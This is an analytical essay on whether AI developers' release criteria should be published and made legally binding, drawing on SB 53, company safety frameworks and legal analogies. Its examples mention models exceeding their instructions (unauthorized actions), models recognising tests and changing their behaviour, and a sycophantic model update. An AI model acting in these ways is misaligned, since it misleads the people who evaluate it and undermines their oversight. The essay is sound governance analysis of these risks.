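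A release criterion is usually less sensitive than the material these disputes are about. An auditor could read Larkfield's 2% limit in a locked room, compare it with the test log and leave without a copy of either. If the limit leaked, a competitor would learn how often Larkfield lets its models exceed their instructions, but not how Larkfield trains them.

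## Whether release criteria should be published and made binding

If a competitor couldn't do much with Larkfield's 2% limit on unauthorized actions, Larkfield has little reason not to publish it. The state could also punish the company for exceeding the limit. Someone can accept the reasons for publishing the limit and still reject punishment.

### The argument for publication

1. Decisions to release a model put outsiders at risk.
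2. A company owes the people it puts at risk reasons that they can check.
3. Nobody can check a criterion that the company has not published.
4. Companies should therefore publish the criteria that decide their releases.

A developer could answer the first premise by saying that all manufacturers put strangers at some risk, and that carmakers don't publish every internal tolerance for their brakes. Many release criteria, such as how much trial customers like a model's tone, have no bearing on anyone's safety. If attackers can already use a rival's model, one more release may also add little danger.

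The first two points limit the premise but don't refute it. Carmakers must meet public safety standards, which is partly why nobody needs to read their internal ones. Criteria about tone can stay private. The point about rivals is weaker, because each of five developers could truthfully say that its own contribution was small, even if together they made dangerous models cheap and easy to find.

The second premise draws on a familiar idea about government. Rost counts an arrangement as legitimate only if its decisions are justified with reasons accessible to the people they bind. But Larkfield is not a government and cannot tax or imprison anyone. One could argue that it owes strangers safe products and compensation for harm, but does not owe them explanations.

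Compensation is a poor remedy for harm on the scale that frameworks address, because people who are killed cannot be compensated. Rost also asks whether anyone holds an uncontrolled power to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. Larkfield has some of that power, since the clinic in the earlier example could not escape the risk from Wren by refusing to buy it. Still, a representative can receive and check the reasons on people's behalf. Few patients read the trial data for their medicines, because a regulator does. The premise therefore supports giving the criterion to somebody independent who acts for the public, which is a weaker requirement than publishing it.

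The third premise is false as it stands, because an auditor or regulator can check an unpublished criterion if the company writes it down and hands it over. A defender of publication has to argue instead that the people at risk cannot check the criterion themselves and must depend on a checker they trust. In November, OpenAI wrote that it holds back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time "to meet our safety standards". Readers cannot compare the model with those standards, and no American agency routinely receives all of them.

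The argument supports a more modest conclusion, that companies should give any criterion that bears on serious danger to an independent body able to check it, or publish the criterion where no such body exists. The case for publication is therefore stronger in California than in the European Union, where the AI Office can already receive some criteria in confidence.

### The argument against binding force

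1. If the law punishes a company for breaking its own promises, the company will promise less.
2. Companies that promise less will release less safe models.
3. Binding force can therefore make releases less safe.

One objection to the first premise is that companies also gain from making promises. A bank may choose Wren because of the rule that its filters must stop 95 attacks, and an enforceable rule is worth more to the bank. Larkfield might then promise more, as manufacturers offer guarantees to win customers. But few customers read a framework closely enough to notice whether it requires "appropriate filters" or filters that stop 95 attacks, so Larkfield can get much of the benefit from the vague version with little of the legal risk. California's lawsuit over OpenAI's safety assurances gives company lawyers another reason to advise saying less.

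The second premise assumes that promises change what companies do. Companies may lose little by withdrawing a promise they were not keeping. Wang and colleagues found public evidence for, on average, only about half of what companies had promised the White House. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi criticizes Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause, but still thinks it better to abandon a commitment openly than to break it silently later.

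A company can weaken a promise without weakening its current safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research centre GovAI, point out that Anthropic kept all its existing protections when it dropped the pledge. A footnote had always made the pledge conditional, letting the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. But Williams and Freund also think that dropping it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking it would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. On that view, the harm from a weaker promise comes later, when a company wants to release a model and the old promise would have made that harder.

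The conclusion is only that binding force "can" backfire, which is easy to accept. Unenforceable promises shrink too, as one of Altman's did. In September, he promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, but nothing bound him to keep the promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the evaluators OpenAI announced in November can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI says that no standards exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the evaluations over time.

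Punishment could also distort a company's conclusions about its models, even if its promises stay the same. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as a reason for its new policy. Under the old one, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to. Suppose Larkfield could be fined for releasing a High model with weak filters. It could weaken the rule on filters, which everyone would see. Or it could decide that Wren's 33 break-ins out of 40 do not amount to High capability, which outsiders would find much harder to challenge. If that happened often, a law could make releases less safe even if no company weakened its framework.

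### What happened before and after SB 53

If companies promise less when the law binds them, their frameworks should have become weaker around 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The main revisions do not fit that pattern neatly.

| Date | Revision | Direction | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its clause on rivals and drops its promise of independent audits | Mixed | Competition; flaws in the old safeguard tests |
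| August 2025 | xAI stops promising outside tests of its safeguards | Weaker | Unknown |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind makes several thresholds less precise | Weaker | Competition |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause and adds Risk Reports | Mixed | Competition; weak regulation elsewhere |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces stricter monitoring and a new framework | Stronger so far | The Hugging Face attack; Astra's abilities |

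Developers weakened their frameworks most clearly before the law took effect. Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's frameworks of February and August 2025 and found that "would" had become "may" in many places. In February, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in some circumstances, but in August it wrote only that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind's framework had given doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but its September version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The September version also lets the company justify a release partly by how little risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, though they caution that a company can simplify its text while improving its practice.

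The law could have affected companies' safety frameworks before it took effect on 1 January. Legislators were debating SB 53 in August and September 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. A company that expects its promises to become binding has a reason to weaken them beforehand. The dates are consistent with both this explanation and ordinary competition.

Anthropic's revision came less than two months after the law, but work on it had begun in February 2025, long before Newsom signed the bill. Anthropic also meets its legal duties mainly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so it had less reason to fear a penalty for breaking the pledge to pause. OpenAI, by contrast, added protections in August 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI denied that these were solely a response to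 the Hugging Face breach and said it was tightening protections more widely as its models improved.

There is better evidence that companies now divide their promises between documents. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one framework to comply with the law and another that sets out their broader approach, and OpenAI's legal framework lacks the duty to halt development. Anthropic says its legal framework covers cyberattacks as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, whereas version 3.0 of its voluntary policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, as Williams and Freund note. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes all of these. A law that specifies which risks a framework must cover may therefore keep a company from dropping them, even if it cannot make the company's commitments about them demanding.

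A proper test would score both of each company's documents, clause by clause, before and after SB 53, and compare the results with those for developers too small to fall under the law's framework requirement. Researchers could reuse the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues developed. They would have to track every version, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had already reached version 3.4 by 8 July. They could repeat the test when New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

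Even then, a dozen companies is a small sample, and scoring documents would test only the first premise. To test the second, researchers would need to know whether models became less safe after a company weakened a promise, for example whether Larkfield's filters stopped fewer attacks. Drafts and emails disclosed in lawsuits might show whether lawyers removed a promise because the law would enforce it.

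### Tests that everyone can see and dangers that nobody foresaw

Publishing a test can ruin it. If Larkfield puts its 500 long jobs online, they may end up in the data it uses to train the next model, which could then score well without behaving better in real work. If it publishes the 100 trial attacks, criminals will know which attacks its filters were built to stop and try something else.

This is a good reason to keep the test items secret, but not the limit. Driving examiners can publish the number of faults that fail a candidate without revealing the route. Keeping the items from the public also doesn't stop Larkfield's own staff, who already have them, from training Wren on the test. To prevent that, an outsider would have to withhold some items from Larkfield. Rost raises the harder problem that disclosure loses much of its value once models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.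 An accurate score may then mislead its readers, whether it is published or seen only by the executives.

A company needs to be able to react to a danger that nobody foresaw, as OpenAI's experience with the sycophantic GPT-4o update shows. The other worry is that fixed criteria would prevent this, but Larkfield could publish binding limits and still reserve the right to withhold Wren for any other safety reason, provided it records the reason.

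Developers rarely use their current flexibility to commit to looking for new dangers. Nine of the twelve frameworks in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored 0% for processes to identify unknown risks, and none scored above 10%. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised a dedicated effort to find such risks, but the 2025 version received no credit for one.

The objection is stronger when new information justifies relaxing a rule, such as evidence that the test was faulty or that the model already on sale has a security flaw that Wren would fix. A binding criterion would need an exception for such cases, and someone other than the executives would have to approve its use.

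### Agencies that must follow their own rules

American courts already hold government agencies to rules that the agencies wrote themselves. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), Joseph Accardi, an Italian facing deportation, had asked the Board of Immigration Appeals to let him stay. The Attorney General's regulations required the Board to use its own judgment. Accardi alleged that the Attorney General had settled the result in advance by circulating a confidential list of "unsavory characters" he wanted to deport, which included Accardi.

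The Supreme Court held that the Attorney General could change his regulations but had to obey them until he did. It gave Accardi a chance to prove his claim, but he failed, and in 1955 the Court accepted that the Board had made its own decision. The list Accardi described was an unpublished criterion that overrode a published rule, much like a private scorecard that lets Larkfield release Wren with filters that stop only 90 attacks.

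The rule has limits. An agency can usually relax procedures that merely keep its business orderly, unless this seriously harms the person complaining. Internal guidance often does not bind the agency. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a woman lost benefits because a Social Security employee did not advise her to apply in writing, as a staff handbook required. The Supreme Court held that the handbook had no legal force. But an agency cannot always use unpublished guidance against people. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Court refused to let the Bureau of Indian Affairs deny assistance under an eligibility rule that appeared only in an internal manual.

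SB 53 makes a developer's framework binding but may not cover a rule that appears only in a blog post. Developers can therefore avoid enforcement by keeping their strictest promises out of the framework, much as agencies can avoid the burdens of formal regulation by putting policy into guidance.

The comparison fails in an important way because an agency needs rules to do the job Congress gives it, and so cannot easily respond to *Accardi* by promising nothing. Larkfield can, as long as its framework covers the subjects on California's list. An agency must also usually give notice and hear comments before it changes a regulation, while Larkfield can change its framework overnight. The remedy also suits Accardi better than the clinic. A court could order a new decision on his deportation before he left the country, but a new decision on Wren would not undo an attack.

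### Procedures that a company files with a regulator

California's electric utilities are a closer match. Their equipment can start wildfires, and the state requires each large utility to write a prevention plan and file it with a state office. The plan might specify how many miles of bare wire the utility will insulate or how often it will inspect its poles. The office can demand changes before approving the plan, and the state's utilities commission can penalize a utility that then fails to substantially comply with it.

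Two features of this arrangement address the worry that companies will promise less. The office can reject a weak plan, and an approved plan helps the utility qualify for a safety certificate. The certificate makes it easier for the utility to recover the costs of a fire from its customers, because the commission starts by presuming that the utility acted reasonably. The utility therefore has a financial reason to submit an adequate plan, even though it stands to lose if it breaks the plan.

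California could not easily offer Larkfield the same bargain. The certificate is valuable because the state controls what utilities charge, but the state does not control the price of Wren. An inspector can also count insulated wires, but an AI model might behave differently during an inspection. Finally, a wildfire plan covers years of work, so a regulator has time to notice that a utility has fallen behind, whereas a release happens on one day and may be impossible to reverse.

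The comparison does show that enforcing a company's own procedures works better when someone reviews their quality first. SB 53 includes no such review. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) notes that the law leaves the choice of standards to the company.

### Options short of full publication

Legislators could choose an option between secrecy and full publication. Larkfield has two criteria, the published rule on filters and the private scorecard, and there are four cases because a model can meet both, only the first, only the second, or neither. An option resolves a case if someone outside Larkfield can tell which case occurred and whether the company followed its rules.

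| Option | Wren passes both and is on sale | Wren fails both and stays in the company | Only the scorecard blocks Wren | Larkfield releases Wren against its published rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the subject and decision rule, but not the test items | Yes, if the system card gives the scores | No | No | Yes, if the system card gives the scores |
| Publish the criterion and scores after release | Yes, but late | No | No | Yes, but late |
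| Give the criterion and all scores to a regulator only | For the regulator | For the regulator | For the regulator | For the regulator |
| Set a legal minimum | No | No | No | Only if Wren falls below the minimum |

Under the first option, Larkfield would announce that it allows unauthorized actions in at most 10 of 500 runs and name the people who can change that limit, without revealing the 500 jobs. It would also have to disclose whether a high score on the scorecard can make up for weak filters, so customers would know that the rule of 95 attacks was negotiable. This option places little burden on the company, but it reveals nothing about a model that never goes on sale, because such a model gets no system card.

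Publishing criteria after release makes sense when knowing them in advance would help attackers. The first customers would have to take the risk without seeing the criteria, and Larkfield could write them to fit the result unless it had filed a dated copy beforehand. Legislators could extend this option to withheld models by requiring the company to publish within, say, 60 days of any final decision. But executives who had to explain every cancelled launch in public might become more reluctant to cancel one.

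A regulator could avoid that problem by receiving the explanation in confidence. Of the four options, only this one could resolve every case, provided that Larkfield must also file the scores of models it withholds. If the scorecard had revealed a danger that other developers were missing, the regulator could warn them. The public would have to trust the regulator to read the files and act on them, which is difficult if it has few staff or the politicians who oversee it want faster releases.

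A legal minimum partly removes the incentive to promise less. Suppose the law requires filters to stop at least 85 of 100 attacks in a state-approved test. Larkfield gains nothing by promising 70, since it must reach 85 anyway. But if the state also fines Larkfield for missing its own rule of 95, the company can avoid that fine by lowering the rule to 85. The law therefore protects the public only up to the minimum, which developers may come to treat as a target.

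Legislators would also struggle to choose the number and keep it current. SB 53 already requires the California Department of Technology to report each year from 2027 on whether the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer need updating. The state could give a similar task to an agency that sets minimum safeguards, although that agency would need far more technical staff.

The options work better together. A criterion that can excuse a breach of the framework should be public before release, because keeping it secret makes the published promise misleading. A criterion that can only block a release could go to a regulator in confidence, since the public loses no promised protection if Larkfield later relaxes it. A legal minimum would limit how far companies could weaken either kind. For promises above that minimum, the state could fine only companies that hide a departure,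 not those that announce one in advance and give reasons. Larkfield would then risk less by promising 95, but its customers could rely on that promise only until the company announced a departure from it.
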